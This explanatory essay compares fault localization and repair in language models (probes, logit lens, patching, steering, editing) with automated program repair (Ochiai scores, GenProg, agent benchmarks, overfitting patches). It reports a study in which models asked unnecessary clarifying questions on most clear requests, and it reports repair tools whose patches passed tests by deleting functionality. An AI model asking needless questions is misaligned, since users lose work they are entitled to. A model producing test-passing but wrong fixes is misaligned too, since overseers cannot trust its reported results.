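# Why finding where a model goes wrong rarely tells you how to repair it

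## Repair in three steps: find the fault, change something, check the result

A large language model is a neural network that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece by a calculation over billions of numbers. It learns those numbers in training, so a recurring mistake can't be traced to a faulty line of code. Researchers can often identify the layers, neurons or directions involved in the mistake by using mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the calculation inside a network works. This is called localization. Repair is a further step, a change meant to remove the failure while keeping everything else that works. Software engineers have worked on both tasks in ordinary programs for decades, in the field of automated program repair. They treat finding the fault, writing the fix and checking the fix as three separate problems.

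*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) follows the open model Qwen-2.5-72B as it computes the determinant of a 4×4 matrix. A determinant is a single number, and one way to compute it is to break the matrix into four smaller determinants and combine them with alternating signs (plus, minus, plus, minus). The model got the size of all four terms right but wrote a minus before the third, where the rule requires a plus. That term should have contributed −120 but contributed +120, so the model calculated 345 − 160 + 120 + 18 and got 323 instead of 83.

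Agarwal and colleagues then read the network layer by layer at the position just before the wrong sign. The preference for a minus settled only around layers 75 and 78 of 80. An engineer could respond by switching off those two layers, subtracting whatever they contribute toward "minus", retraining only them on determinants, or ignoring the finding and retraining the whole model. Knowing the location is not enough to decide among these. The same layers also push toward a minus in solutions that the model gets right, so any change that weakens the push will affect correct minus signs as well as wrong ones.

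### The pipeline in software

Most program repair systems follow three steps, which Liu, Koyuncu and colleagues (2018) describe in *You Cannot Fix What You Cannot Find!* as fault localization, patch generation and patch validation. If a patch, or change to the code, fails validation, the system generates another, working down a ranked list of suspected fault locations until one passes or time runs out.

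The ranking usually comes from tests. The system runs every test, records which statements each one executed, and gives high scores to statements that failing tests run and passing tests skip. A popular score, Ochiai, rates a statement s as

failed(s) / √[(failed(s) + passed(s)) × (failed(s) + failed(¬s))]

where failed(s) and passed(s) count the failing and passing tests that execute s, and failed(¬s) counts the failing tests that do not. Suppose a program has ten tests and two of them fail. A statement that both failing tests and one passing test execute scores 2/√(3 × 2), about 0.82. A statement that all ten execute scores 2/√(10 × 2), about 0.45. The score measures how closely running a statement goes together with failing. It carries no hint of what the statement ought to have been.

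Choosing the right change can be hard even when the fault has been located exactly. *Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Pradel and Roychoudhury, 2019) gives the example of a short function that sorts triangles into invalid, equilateral, isosceles and scalene. The fault is in the condition that should recognise isosceles triangles by checking whether any two sides are equal (a == b or b == c or a == c). A repair tool that knows the exact line can still miss the fix. A tool that only swaps one operator for another can't produce the right condition, because the fix needs more than a changed operator. A tool that borrows code from elsewhere in the program also struggles, because the comparison a == c appears nowhere else.

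Another family of tools treats the faulty condition as an unknown function f(a, b, c) and works out from the tests what f has to return. For the triangle program, the answer is "true" for sides (2,2,3), (3,2,2) and (2,3,2), and "false" for (2,3,4). The tool then builds a condition that gives those four answers. Many conditions do, including "the sides add up to less than 8", which doesn't check whether the triangle is isosceles.

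Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, call a patch plausible if it produces correct outputs on every input in the test suite. A correct patch also removes the fault on all relevant inputs and breaks nothing that anyone wanted. A repair overfits when it passes the acceptance tests but fails to fix the general fault or damages behaviour that no test covers. *Automated Program Repair* gives an extreme example, a triangle function that lists the test inputs and returns the expected answer for each. Less extreme cases are common. Qi and colleagues found that most plausible patches from three early systems amounted to deleting functionality.

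The underlying problem is that a test suite only partly specifies what a program should do, and it is usually the only specification available. This problem has persisted through several generations of repair tools. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) describes the same three stages and uses the same working definition of success, a patched program that passes its tests. Language models now write many of the patches and can propose a wider range of changes than older tools with fixed templates. According to *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026), that flexibility also produces more patches that are plausible but wrong.

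### What there is to change inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and an embedding table turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers). The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which reads from it and adds to it. This running vector is called the residual stream, and there is one at every token position. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare it to a highway through the network in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods for changing models.

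A layer has two blocks. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at the end of a formula can take up something from its beginning. The MLP, or feed-forward block, works on each position by itself. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer does this to the stream x:

x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Neither block overwrites the existing vector, so the final vector is the sum of everything the layers have contributed. A researcher can separate it into those contributions.

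The MLP is made up of neurons. *Mind the Gaps* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of repairing models that write code, describes a neuron as a number and a direction. The number, called the activation, depends on the input, while the direction is a fixed "write vector". The neuron multiplies the vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit makes a token more likely to come next. For the determinant, the relevant quantity is the logit of "−" minus the logit of "+".

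A repair can change either the weights or the activations. The weights are the learned numbers in the embedding table, the attention matrices and the write vectors. They stay the same for every input, like the text of a program. The activations are the values the network computes afresh for each input, like the contents of a program's variables while it runs.

### Ways of locating a failure

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to read some property off the activations at one place in a network. If it succeeds, the information is there in readable form, but the model may not use it. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) built a small simulated workspace in which a model must either act on a request or ask a question. Typically, a failing model is told to ship the draft addressed to Sam, and it asks which draft the user means even though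 the workspace contains only one such draft. Four of the five models they studied asked unnecessary questions like this on 84 to 90 percent of clear requests. Ambiguity detection worked in those four, since a probe could read from the activations that the request was unambiguous even when the model went on to ask. Changing that internal signal did not change the decision.

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as though the network ended there, and shows which token scores highest at that depth. The result can also mislead. For the wrong minus in Qwen's determinant, the lens gives "−" a lead of 4.82 logits before any layer has run. The lead then falls below zero through the middle of the network and becomes positive to stay only near the end. Agarwal and colleagues traced the early lead to the token just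 before the sign, a pair of closing brackets whose embedding favours a following minus whatever the matrix contains. Taking the highest point of the curve as the site of the fault would have wrongly placed it in the embedding table.

Direct logit attribution uses the fact that the final stream is a sum. A researcher takes the vector that one layer or neuron added and calculates how many logits it contributed to "−" over "+". This credits the components that write the answer directly but misses those that work by feeding later layers. Like the lens, it reads the network without disturbing it.

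In ablation, the researcher sets a component's output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and checks whether the answer changes. A change is evidence that the model depended on the component. No change is harder to interpret, because several layers may write the same thing and the model may not need every one of them. Agarwal and colleagues found that in several of their models, removing one layer had little effect but removing five together had a large effect.

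In activation patching, the researcher replaces an internal activation with the corresponding one from another run and measures how the output changes. The second run's input usually differs in one chosen respect, so the method finds the places through which that difference reaches the output. The choice of second input therefore affects what the experiment locates. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for localization methods, gives the example of a sentence whose correct completion is a person's name. If the second input swaps in a random name, the experiment locates whatever makes the model prefer the right name to a random one, which is a different task from producing the right name. Causal tracing, a well-known variant, adds noise to the words "Space Needle" until the model stops answering "Seattle", then restores the clean activations one place at a time to see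 which of them bring the answer back. A circuit is a connected set of components, isolated through many such tests, that can produce a behaviour largely on its own.

All of these methods need a unit to test, and single neurons are awkward units because many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained separately to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. The dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the vector has dimensions. The entries are called features, and a good one corresponds to a single recognisable concept, such as food. Features are finer units than neurons, but an ablation or patching experiment is still needed to show what each one does in the model, and they may not work better than neurons. When Mueller and colleagues compared ways of locating the variables that models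 use to solve a task, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the plain coordinates of the vector. A method that learns its directions with supervision did best.

### Three kinds of repair

Model editing makes a small, computed change to chosen weights to alter one fact or behaviour. Gu and colleagues edit models whose knowledge of a software library is out of date. In their running example, a new release has removed the `loop` parameter from the function `wait_for`, but the model still passes it. Their method compares the model's predictions with a correct reference answer, token by token, and finds where the correct token scores below another token or barely above it. It then picks a set of neurons and solves a small system of linear equations for the change in their write vectors that puts the correct tokens ahead by a margin. A few rounds take 2.7 seconds on average and need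 no training run.

Fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples of the wanted behaviour and leaves it to an optimisation procedure to find the weight changes. It can adjust every weight or only a selected part. LoRA, a cheap and popular form, freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices that add to them. Zhang and colleagues put targeted editing and restricted fine-tuning into one formula:

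new weights = old weights + M ⊙ Δ

Δ is the change, M is a mask that blocks it everywhere outside the permitted places, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The procedure looks for the Δ that minimises the loss on the target behaviour plus a second loss, weighted by λ, that penalises drift from the old model on inputs where nothing should change. Localization can supply M, but the change itself and the examples behind both losses have to come from elsewhere. In software terms, the examples for the two losses are the specification and the regression tests.

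Steering changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves the weights alone. The most common method takes the average activation on prompts that show a behaviour, subtracts the average on prompts that show its opposite to get a direction v, and adds αv to the residual stream, where α sets the strength. To remove a direction instead, steering subtracts α times the activation's component along it, so α = 1 deletes the component and a larger α reverses its sign. Because the weights don't change, steering is easy to undo by stopping the intervention, but it has to run every time the model does.

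A location that works for one kind of repair may not work for another. Zavattari and colleagues found a direction and showed that pushing along it turned most needless questions into correct actions in all five of their models. But a LoRA confined to the layers around that site reliably repaired only one of the models.

### Where the comparison with software holds, and where it fails

Researchers have used the software recipe on neural networks since before language models. Gu and colleagues describe how earlier researchers ranked suspicious neurons or weights, searched for a modification, and tested it on the failing input and a set of regression inputs. The recipe makes sense here because a model with billions of weights offers far more possible changes than anyone could try, so something has to narrow the search. Any change can also damage something that worked before, and the evidence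 that a repair worked is always a finite set of tests.

A programmer can read or delete a single line of a program and usually say which behaviours depend on it. Neural networks appear to store more features than they have neurons, as overlapping directions, so one neuron takes part in many unrelated computations and one behaviour is spread over many neurons. This weakens an assumption that mostly holds in program repair, that the part causing a fault is also the part to edit. Gu and colleagues tested this assumption in three code-writing models. They ranked neurons by how much they contributed to a failure, according to a standard attribution method, and separately by how suitable they were for patching. The overlap between the two top groups, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons in either group, was only 0.15 to 0.20. Two lists of 100 neurons with that overlap would share 26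 to 33.

Readers can also learn what code is meant to do from its variable names, comments and documentation. Once they know what the isosceles check is for, anyone who remembers school geometry can see that it is wrong. Layer 78 of Qwen has no comparable description. A task can be fully specified without any specification for the model's parts. The definition of a determinant fixes the sign of the third term, but not what any particular layer should add to the residual stream. So a researcher can show that a layer contributed to a wrong answer without being able to call the layer itself defective. Layer 78 does much the same thing when Qwen's answer is right.

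The last difference is that language models have no reference fixes against which to check a repair. Software researchers do have them. Defects4J, a standard collection of bugs from real Java projects, held 395 bugs in the version that Liu and colleagues used, each with the fix written by the project's own developers. Researchers can check a tool's location against the lines the developers changed, and its patch against the developers' patch. *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) compared successful repairs of the same bug and found that they changed different lines in 44.7 percent of cases on Defects4J and 39.3 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a newer benchmark. The developers' fix is therefore one acceptable location among several, but it is still an independent reference. Qwen's sign errors have no such reference, because no one has repaired them by hand and recorded which weights to change.

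That leaves only the model's behaviour to check. For the narrow fault, this can be easier than checking a software patch, because a short script can generate thousands of new matrices with exact determinants, while a Java project may have only one failing test. A correct patch must also not break anything people wanted, which is much harder to test in a general-purpose model. Qwen also writes letters, translates and answers questions about history, and no test suite covers all of it.

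## How much knowing the faulty line helps in software repair

Researchers use reference fixes, like those in Defects4J, to measure how much knowing a bug's location helps in repairing it. They run a repair tool on the same bugs with the right location, with a wrong one and with none, and count the repairs. The results have changed as the tools have developed from programs that filled in fixed templates to language-model agents that search a codebase themselves.

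### What a suspiciousness score measures

Most of the older tools relied on spectrum-based fault localization, which ranks statements by comparing the failing and passing tests that run them. In the Ochiai score, the failing tests that run a statement and those that skip it add up to all the failing tests, so the formula shortens to

Suppose a program has two failing tests and eight passing ones. Statement A runs in both failing tests and two passing ones, so its Ochiai score is 2/√(4 × 2), or 0.71, where the final 2 is the total number of failing tests. Statement B runs in one failing test and no passing ones, so its score is 1/√(1 × 2), which is also 0.71.

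The formula ranks A and B equally because it uses only counts of which tests ran each line. But if a single fault caused both failures, B can't be that fault, because one of the tests failed without running it.

A line can also score high because it runs as a consequence of the fault. Suppose the program has a line that writes "invalid result" to a log whenever a calculation goes wrong. Both failing tests run it and no passing test does, so it gets the maximum score of 1, although deleting it would repair nothing. Because the score measures only association, someone has to change a statement and run the tests again to find out whether it causes the failure.

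Ties are also common, because statements that follow one another without a branch run in the same tests and get the same score. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, tried to localize faults in 488 short, incorrect programs written by language models. Even with a large set of tests, the top-scoring statements often covered more than 60 percent of the function, which is too much to show where the fault is.

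Some faults consist of missing code, so a ranking of lines can at best point to a neighbouring one. *From Finding to Fixing* found that fixes that only add lines made up 28.8 percent of developers' fixes in Defects4J and 20 percent in SWE-bench Verified.

### Template-based tools depended on the location

Liu and colleagues measured how often this kind of ranking found the fault. They examined 14 repair systems, at least 11 of which used Ochiai, and ran the most common set-up on the 395 bugs then in Defects4J. The ranked list included a faulty line for 263 bugs, with one in first place for 45 and in the top ten for 140. For the other 132 bugs, a repair tool could try every line in the list without reaching a faulty one. Six alternative formulas did about as well as Ochiai. With a newer version of the software that records which tests run which lines, the list included a faulty line for 321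 bugs, but a faulty line came first for only 38.

Bugs that some system had fixed correctly tended to rank higher than bugs that no system had fixed. This doesn't prove that the higher ranking helped, because an easy bug may be easy both to find and to fix. *From Finding to Fixing* later reported the same pattern in language-model agents. Working without any list of locations, the model GPT-5.6 Luna repaired 79.2 percent of the Defects4J bugs for which a method called AutoFL ranked a correct location first, and 63.0 percent of those for which AutoFL found no correct location.

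Liu and colleagues also ran a more direct test with kPAR, a simple repair tool they built that applies six fix templates drawn from human-written patches. They ran it on the same bugs from four starting points, for up to three hours per bug. They counted a plausible patch as correct if it had the same effect as the developers' fix.

| Starting point for kPAR | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
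|---|---|---|
| Ochiai ranking only | 49 | 18 |
| Ranking within the faulty file | 48 | 22 |
| Ranking within the faulty method | 49 | 23 |
| Exact faulty lines | 55 | 36 |

Giving kPAR the exact faulty lines doubled the number of correct repairs, while the number of plausible ones rose by only six. Much of the gain therefore came from avoiding wrong patches. kPAR stops at the first patch that passes the tests, so each non-faulty line near the top of its list is a chance to stop too early. Giving it only the faulty file added four correct repairs. Without that information, kPAR had stopped at a wrong patch in irrelevant code in two of those cases, and in the other two it had run out of time before reaching a line far down the list. Giving it the lines added another 13, including seven for bugs whose faulty lines the ranking had missed.

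kPAR failed to repair 359 of the 395 bugs correctly even when it was given the exact faulty lines, so a missing location can't explain those failures. For most bugs, trying the six templates for three hours was not enough.

### Models that see only their prompt

A language model can write repairs that fit no template, but without tools it still needs someone else to find the faulty code. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* tested GPT-5-mini on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which come from Python projects and start from a written issue. The model wrote one patch per task and could not browse the project or run anything. Its prompt held one of 61 combinations of files, functions and marked lines, with the faulty ones identified from the developers' fixes. Here and in the other recent studies below, a repair means a patch that passes the benchmark's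 tests.

GPT-5-mini solved 3.6 percent of the tasks when given only the issue text, and 56.2 percent when also given the full text of the faulty files. This gain is weak evidence that knowing the fault's location helps with repair, because in the first condition the model had to patch code it could not see.

Marking the exact faulty lines added little once the model had the files. Across 12 combinations of files and functions, the effect ranged from 12 fewer solved tasks to 9 more. Each combination ran only once, so differences of this size may be due to chance. Marking ten extra lines on either side did no better, with changes from 21 fewer to 8 more. The best prompt, which solved 63.4 percent of tasks, combined the exact lines with related files and functions that a language model picked. Prompts of this kind averaged eight or nine files, while the faulty files alone averaged just over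 one. The extra code may help by showing how the rest of the project uses the faulty part, though the experiment didn't test that explanation.

In *PATCHEVAL*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found a clearer benefit from marking the exact lines. They gave GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 the vulnerable function for each of 230 known security flaws in Go, JavaScript and Python programs. The three models repaired 46.3 flaws on average when the prompt marked no line, and 54.3 when it marked the lines that the official patch changed. All three improved. When the prompt instead marked a random line within five lines of the right place, the average was 47.0.

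The two results are not directly comparable because PATCHEVAL tested older models and security flaws differ from ordinary bugs. The issues in SWE-bench Verified also contain clues to the bug's location, such as function names, so marking the faulty line adds less information.

### Repairing the line or starting again

Neither study can separate the benefit of knowing the fault's location from the benefit of another try. A model that fails once may succeed on a second attempt without guidance. It may also do better with a small edit simply because there is less room for new mistakes. Jha tested both possibilities by giving each failed program three treatments, with 16 attempts per treatment.

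In the first treatment, the model replaced the lines with the highest Ochiai score and left the rest of the program unchanged. In the matched control, it replaced an equally long stretch of code at a random place in the same program. In the last, it wrote a new solution from the original problem, without seeing the failed program or the test results.

The public tests, the only ones a real user would have, gave a usable fault location for 44 of the 488 failed programs, or 9 percent. The largest group of failures, 212 programs, passed every public test and failed only hidden ones, so there was no visible failure to trace. Jha therefore ran the main comparison on 177 programs whose faults could be located with a stronger set of tests.

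| Treatment | Successful attempts | Programs repaired at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the located lines | 4.3% | 12 |
| Replace random lines | 1.1% | 2 |
| Write a new solution | 10.1% | 49 |

The located lines did better than random ones, but this is only weak evidence that the location carried information, since the difference was not statistically reliable in any single model. The evidence that starting again worked better than targeted edits was much stronger. It did so in two of the three models and in a fourth that Jha added as a check, where 11.9 percent of new solutions succeeded, compared with 0.6 percent of targeted edits. The third model, Gemma-4-26B, showed no clear difference.

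Targeted edits did poorly partly because the surrounding code led the model to repeat its old answer. In 48.9 percent of the targeted attempts, it reproduced exactly the text that Jha had removed. Removing five lines instead of the typical one cut these repeats to under 5 percent, but the targeted edits still did worse than new solutions.

Targeted edits took far fewer generated tokens, about 22 per attempt compared with 371 for a new solution. Even so, 16 targeted attempts together repaired only 6.8 percent of the programs, while a single new solution repaired 10.1 percent with about the same number of tokens. Targeted edits were the better choice only when the token budget was too small for one new solution.

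These were short, self-contained programs, which a model can easily rewrite from scratch, unlike a project of several thousand files. Jha also cites an opposite result by Luan and colleagues, who studied failures in systems of several cooperating language models. Going back to a point chosen from the symptoms and regenerating everything after it repaired 20.15 percent of 536 failures, compared with 6.90 percent for an unguided rerun. In that study, the location marked where to start again and the models could change everything that followed, whereas Jha's targeted edits were confined to a gap of a few lines.

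### Agents that can search for themselves

An agent is a language model that can use tools, look at the results and decide what to do next. The agents in *From Finding to Fixing* could search a whole project, edit its files and run its tests through a command line. The study tested six recent localization methods, three on SWE-bench Verified and three on the 854 bugs now in Defects4J. It ran each method with three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-v4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) and compared the agent's repairs with and without the method's list of suspicious locations in the prompt. This gave 18 comparisons and 16,248 recorded attempts, including the unassisted runs.

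The lists did not help the agents repair more bugs. The success rate fell in 17 of the 18 comparisons, with changes between −4.45 and +0.40 percentage points. None of the declines remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the study is better evidence that the lists don't help than that they do harm.

The agents hardly needed the list. In 88.6 to 99.4 percent of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, they opened a file that the developers had changed without being given one. With a list, they opened such a file 0.1 to 2 steps sooner, where a step is one response from the model. In a sample of 40 unassisted attempts that the researchers read closely, 30 began with a search for names from the bug report or failing test. In 13, the agent switched to a different location after reading more code.

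A shorter search usually saved tokens during the repair itself, by up to 31.3 percent. But the localization methods also run on language models, and when their tokens were included, the total rose in 13 of the 18 comparisons and more than doubled in two. In a separate experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna, the researchers supplied the names of the faulty functions and classes from the developers' fixes, which saved up to 39.2 percent. That figure is an upper limit because it excludes any tokens needed to find those locations.

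Wei and colleagues had found a much larger effect a year earlier. All three of their agents, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, repaired fewer security flaws when they had to find the vulnerable function themselves. The counts fell from 53 to 32 for SWE-Agent, from 49 to 43 for OpenHands and from 43 to 29 for Claude Code.

Two differences probably explain much of the gap. Wei and colleagues compared a perfect location with none, while the lists in *From Finding to Fixing* contained errors. The older agents may also have been worse at searching for this kind of flaw, in which case they were given a location they could not reliably find on their own.

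Another experiment in *From Finding to Fixing* supports the idea that telling an agent where the fault is helps most when the agent would struggle to find it. The researchers rewrote the issues in SWE-bench Verified to remove direct clues to the fault's location while keeping the description of the problem. GPT-5.6 Luna's unassisted success rate fell from 73.4 to 68.4 percent. Naming the faulty files added 4.0 points with the rewritten issues, compared with 0.8 with the originals.

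### What a wrong location costs

Real localization methods make mistakes, and experiments that supply perfect locations don't show how those mistakes affect repair. *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models* (Campos, Shariffdeen and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on bugs in Java, JavaScript, Python and PHP. Repair rates dropped sharply when the locations came from an automatic spectrum-based ranking instead of the developers' fixes, especially when the ranking could not reliably identify the faulty function.

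Marking the wrong line can be worse than marking none. When Wei and colleagues marked a line in the right function but more than five lines from the fault, the models averaged 42.7 repairs, compared with 46.3 for the same models with no line marked. The models were still given the whole function, so the mark must have drawn their attention away from the fault.

The same imbalance appears in *From Finding to Fixing*. One of its localization methods, OrcaLoca, gave GPT-5.6 Luna a list of suspected bug locations for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The first entry was correct for 351 tasks (70 percent), and the agent solved three more of these than it had without the list. It solved 13 fewer of the 106 tasks whose lists had no correct entry, and one fewer of the 43 where a correct entry appeared lower down. Overall, the agent solved 11 fewer tasks with the lists than without them.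 This was the most lopsided case, but success on bugs whose lists had no correct entry fell in 16 of the 18 comparisons.

When every file on a list was wrong, agents usually looked at one of those files first but often found a right one afterward. Their success rate depended heavily on the model. On Defects4J, DeepSeek-v4 Flash found a right file in 88 to 95 percent of such cases, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did in 35 to 49 percent.

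The researchers also read 40 attempts in which the list contained no correct location. In 23 of them, the agent made its main change in the suggested code, and nine of those patches passed the tests. In the other 17, it made that change elsewhere, and 13 patches passed. This is only weak evidence that a list does the most damage when the agent accepts it without checking, because the bugs in the two groups may have differed in difficulty.

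### Knowing the place and knowing the cause

Knowing the cause of a fault comes close to knowing the fix, because the cause is what the code does wrong, while the location is only which code to look at. In the triangle program, the location is the isosceles condition, and the cause is that the condition never compares a with c.

*From Finding to Fixing* measured separately how much knowing a bug's location and knowing its cause helped GPT-5.6 Luna repair it. The locations came from the developers' fixes. For the causes, an agent read each fix and described why the bug occurred, but was told not to mention where or how to make the repair. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. SWE-bench Multimodal adds images to the bug reports, and the bugs in SWE-bench Pro need larger fixes, which change almost four files on average.

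| Help supplied | Verified | Verified, location clues removed | Multimodal | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4 | 68.4 | 33.3 | 50.2 |
| Faulty files | 74.2 | 72.4 | 34.6 | 52.0 |
| Faulty functions and classes | 76.2 | 73.0 | 35.2 | 53.8 |
| Cause | 77.8 | 75.4 | 40.0 | 52.9 |
| Functions, classes and cause | 80.0 | 81.4 | 42.1 | 52.9 |

Outside SWE-bench Pro, knowing the cause helped more than knowing the most precise location, and knowing both helped most. On Pro, adding the cause to the location didn't help. The scores of 53.8 and 52.9 percent there differ by only two bugs, and each task ran once, so the ordering on Pro means little. The cause may not have helped there because a short description of it gives limited guidance for a fix spread across several files.

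These results probably overstate what an automatic diagnosis could achieve. The agent that wrote the descriptions could see the correct fix, so the descriptions were accurate and may have hinted at the fix despite the instructions. A tool working on a new bug would have to infer the cause from the failure, and a wrong diagnosis could mislead the repair agent as a wrong location can. Even with the correct cause and location, the repair agent failed on a fifth of the original tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

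The experiments of Wei and colleagues also suggest that explaining a flaw helps models repair it more than marking the exact lines does. The standard prompt described the security flaw and gave an example of how developers had fixed a similar one. Removing both the description and the example cut the average for the three models from 46.3 repairs to 27.0, although the prompt still contained the vulnerable function. Marking the exact lines had added only eight repairs.

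Test feedback had the largest effect. When Wei and colleagues gave the models the errors and failed tests and let them revise their patches for up to five rounds, the average rose to about 105. Each failed test showed the model something specific that was still wrong. But the feedback came from the same checks that determined whether a patch counted as a repair, so some of the gain may reflect revisions that passed those checks without removing the flaw.

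## Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

Most studies count a bug as repaired when the patched program passes its tests, so their counts are only as reliable as those tests. Researchers who checked passing patches in other ways found that many were wrong, including almost all of those from some early repair tools. Some of the wrong patches changed the same line as the developers' fix, so finding the right place did not ensure a correct repair.

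### How a search for a passing patch works

GenProg, an early and widely studied tool for C programs, searches for patches by trial and error. As Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) explain in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, GenProg selects statements that the failing tests run. It then makes a batch of random variants of the program by deleting some of those statements or copying in statements from elsewhere in the program. It scores each variant by how many tests it passes. Higher-scoring variants are more likely to survive into the next batch, where GenProg combines and alters them again. The search ends when a variant passes every test or time runs out.

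A made-up function from a banking program shows how such a search can go wrong. It should refuse a withdrawal larger than the balance, and it returns −1 to signal a refusal.

```
int withdraw(int balance, int amount) {
    if (amount >= balance)
        return -1;
    return balance - amount;
}
```

The comparison should be `>`, because customers may withdraw their full balance. Suppose the test suite contains only the first two calls in this table.

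| Call | Right answer | Faulty program | Program with the check deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| withdraw(100, 30) | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| withdraw(100, 100) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| withdraw(100, 500), untested | −1 | −1 | −400 |

Deleting the `if` statement makes both tests pass, but the bank now lets anyone overdraw. The search can't rule out this patch because neither test covers an overdraft. The right fix changes one operator, but GenProg only deletes and copies whole statements, so it could make that fix only if the corrected statement already existed elsewhere in the program.

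Qi and colleagues found the same pattern in real software. The image library libtiff had a badly written check for integer overflow. One test set off the check by mistake, and no test depended on the check working. The generated patches removed the check, reopening a security hole from an earlier version that let remote attackers run their own code. Other patches stopped programs from doing standard jobs, such as decompressing ordinary files.

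### GenProg's reported repairs

GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. Similar success had been reported for two related tools: RSRepair, which searches at random, and AE, which searches in a fixed order. Qi and colleagues obtained the patches and first reran the tests they had supposedly passed.

Only 110 of GenProg's 414 patches passed the tests. The rest were accepted because of errors in the testing set-up. For libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended without reporting an error, not that its output was correct. For the programming language PHP, the script that ran the tests was written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched version. A patch that crashed PHP could therefore crash the test script too, and GenProg counted some of those crashes as passes.

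Qi and colleagues then examined each plausible patch, and for every wrong one they had or wrote a test that exposed the mistake.

| Tool | Defects reported as repaired | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | 27 of 105 | 3 |

Most of the plausible patches looked more complicated, but had the same effect as a single change that deleted functionality, either by removing code or by inserting a command that exited the function or program early. This was true of 104 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 37 of RSRepair's 44, and 22 of AE's 27.

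Kali, in the last row, is a tool from Qi and colleagues that only removes functionality. It deletes a statement, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or makes a function return early. It produced correct patches for at least as many defects as each of the other three tools. For two of the three defects it fixed correctly, the developers' own fix also just deleted an `if` statement.

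Kali often changed code in the right place but in the wrong way. It produced only wrong patches for 24 defects. Its patch changed the same line as the developers' patch for 13 of these and the same function for another five. For one bug in the web server lighttpd, Kali deleted code that the developers had kept but put inside an `if` statement. Qi and colleagues recommended giving such patches to human developers as clues, since they often pointed to the faulty code and the behaviour involved.

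### Weak tests and missing patches

Stronger tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches, so weak tests were not the only problem. Qi and colleagues repaired the test scripts, added the tests that exposed the wrong patches, and reran GenProg on every defect it had previously patched incorrectly. It produced 13 new patches for two of the defects, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests to rule those out, GenProg produced no patches.

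With the stronger tests, GenProg no longer accepted wrong patches, but it still didn't find correct ones, probably because the correct patch for most defects was not among the changes it could make. The search space of SPR, a later tool that can also change conditions inside statements, contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects. Only three of those patches were also in GenProg's search space. Qi and colleagues also cite a study of more than 7,000 changes by human programmers in six projects, which found that only 3 to 17 percent of the changes could be built entirely from existing lines of code.

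GenProg's scoring may have made the search even harder. Most of the defects had one failing test, so the unpatched program already passed all the others. A variant that was close to the right fix scored no higher than the original, so the scores couldn't guide the search toward it. A genetic search then behaves much like a random one, and RSRepair's developers had reported that random search found patches faster.

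The two causes call for different remedies. More tests help a tool reject wrong patches, while a larger search space is more likely to contain the right one. But a larger space doesn't help the tool choose among the patches that pass. SPR's first passing patch was correct for 12 of the 20 defects that it could in principle repair. Prophet, another tool, reached 14. It ranked candidates by their resemblance to successful human patches, using information that the tests did not contain.

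Language models can write any change, which largely removes the limit on the search space. But a model still has to generate the right change, and someone still has to recognise that it is right.

### Incomplete fixes and new faults

A patch that passes the tests can be wrong in two ways, which *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) defines by whether the program handled an input correctly before the repair. An incomplete fix leaves the program mishandling some of the inputs it mishandled before, and a regression, or breakage, makes it mishandle some inputs it used to handle correctly.

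In the banking example, the faulty inputs are those where the amount equals the balance. Deleting the check corrects them all but breaks every input where the amount is larger, so the patch is a pure regression. A patch that returned 0 only when both numbers were 100 would be an incomplete fix. It would pass the same two tests and break nothing, but a customer with 80 in the account still couldn't withdraw 80. An edited language model can fail in the same two ways.

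Yu and colleagues tested patches from Nopol, a Java repair tool that builds conditions to fit the tests. Nopol found a plausible patch for 42 of 224 bugs in Defects4J. Extra tests exposed 26 of these patches as wrong. Nineteen caused regressions and 13 were incomplete, with six counted in both groups. The other 16 passed the extra tests, but the researchers read them and judged only two to be correct.

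Reading patches is not fully reliable either. An earlier group had read Nopol's patches and judged five correct. Yu and colleagues ran generated tests on those five, read the patches themselves, and concluded that three were wrong.

### Judging a patch on tests the tool has not seen

Reading patches is also slow, so Smith and colleagues borrowed a method from machine learning. They gave the repair tool one set of tests and used a second, independent set to judge its patches. A patch that passes the first set but fails some tests in the second has overfitted.

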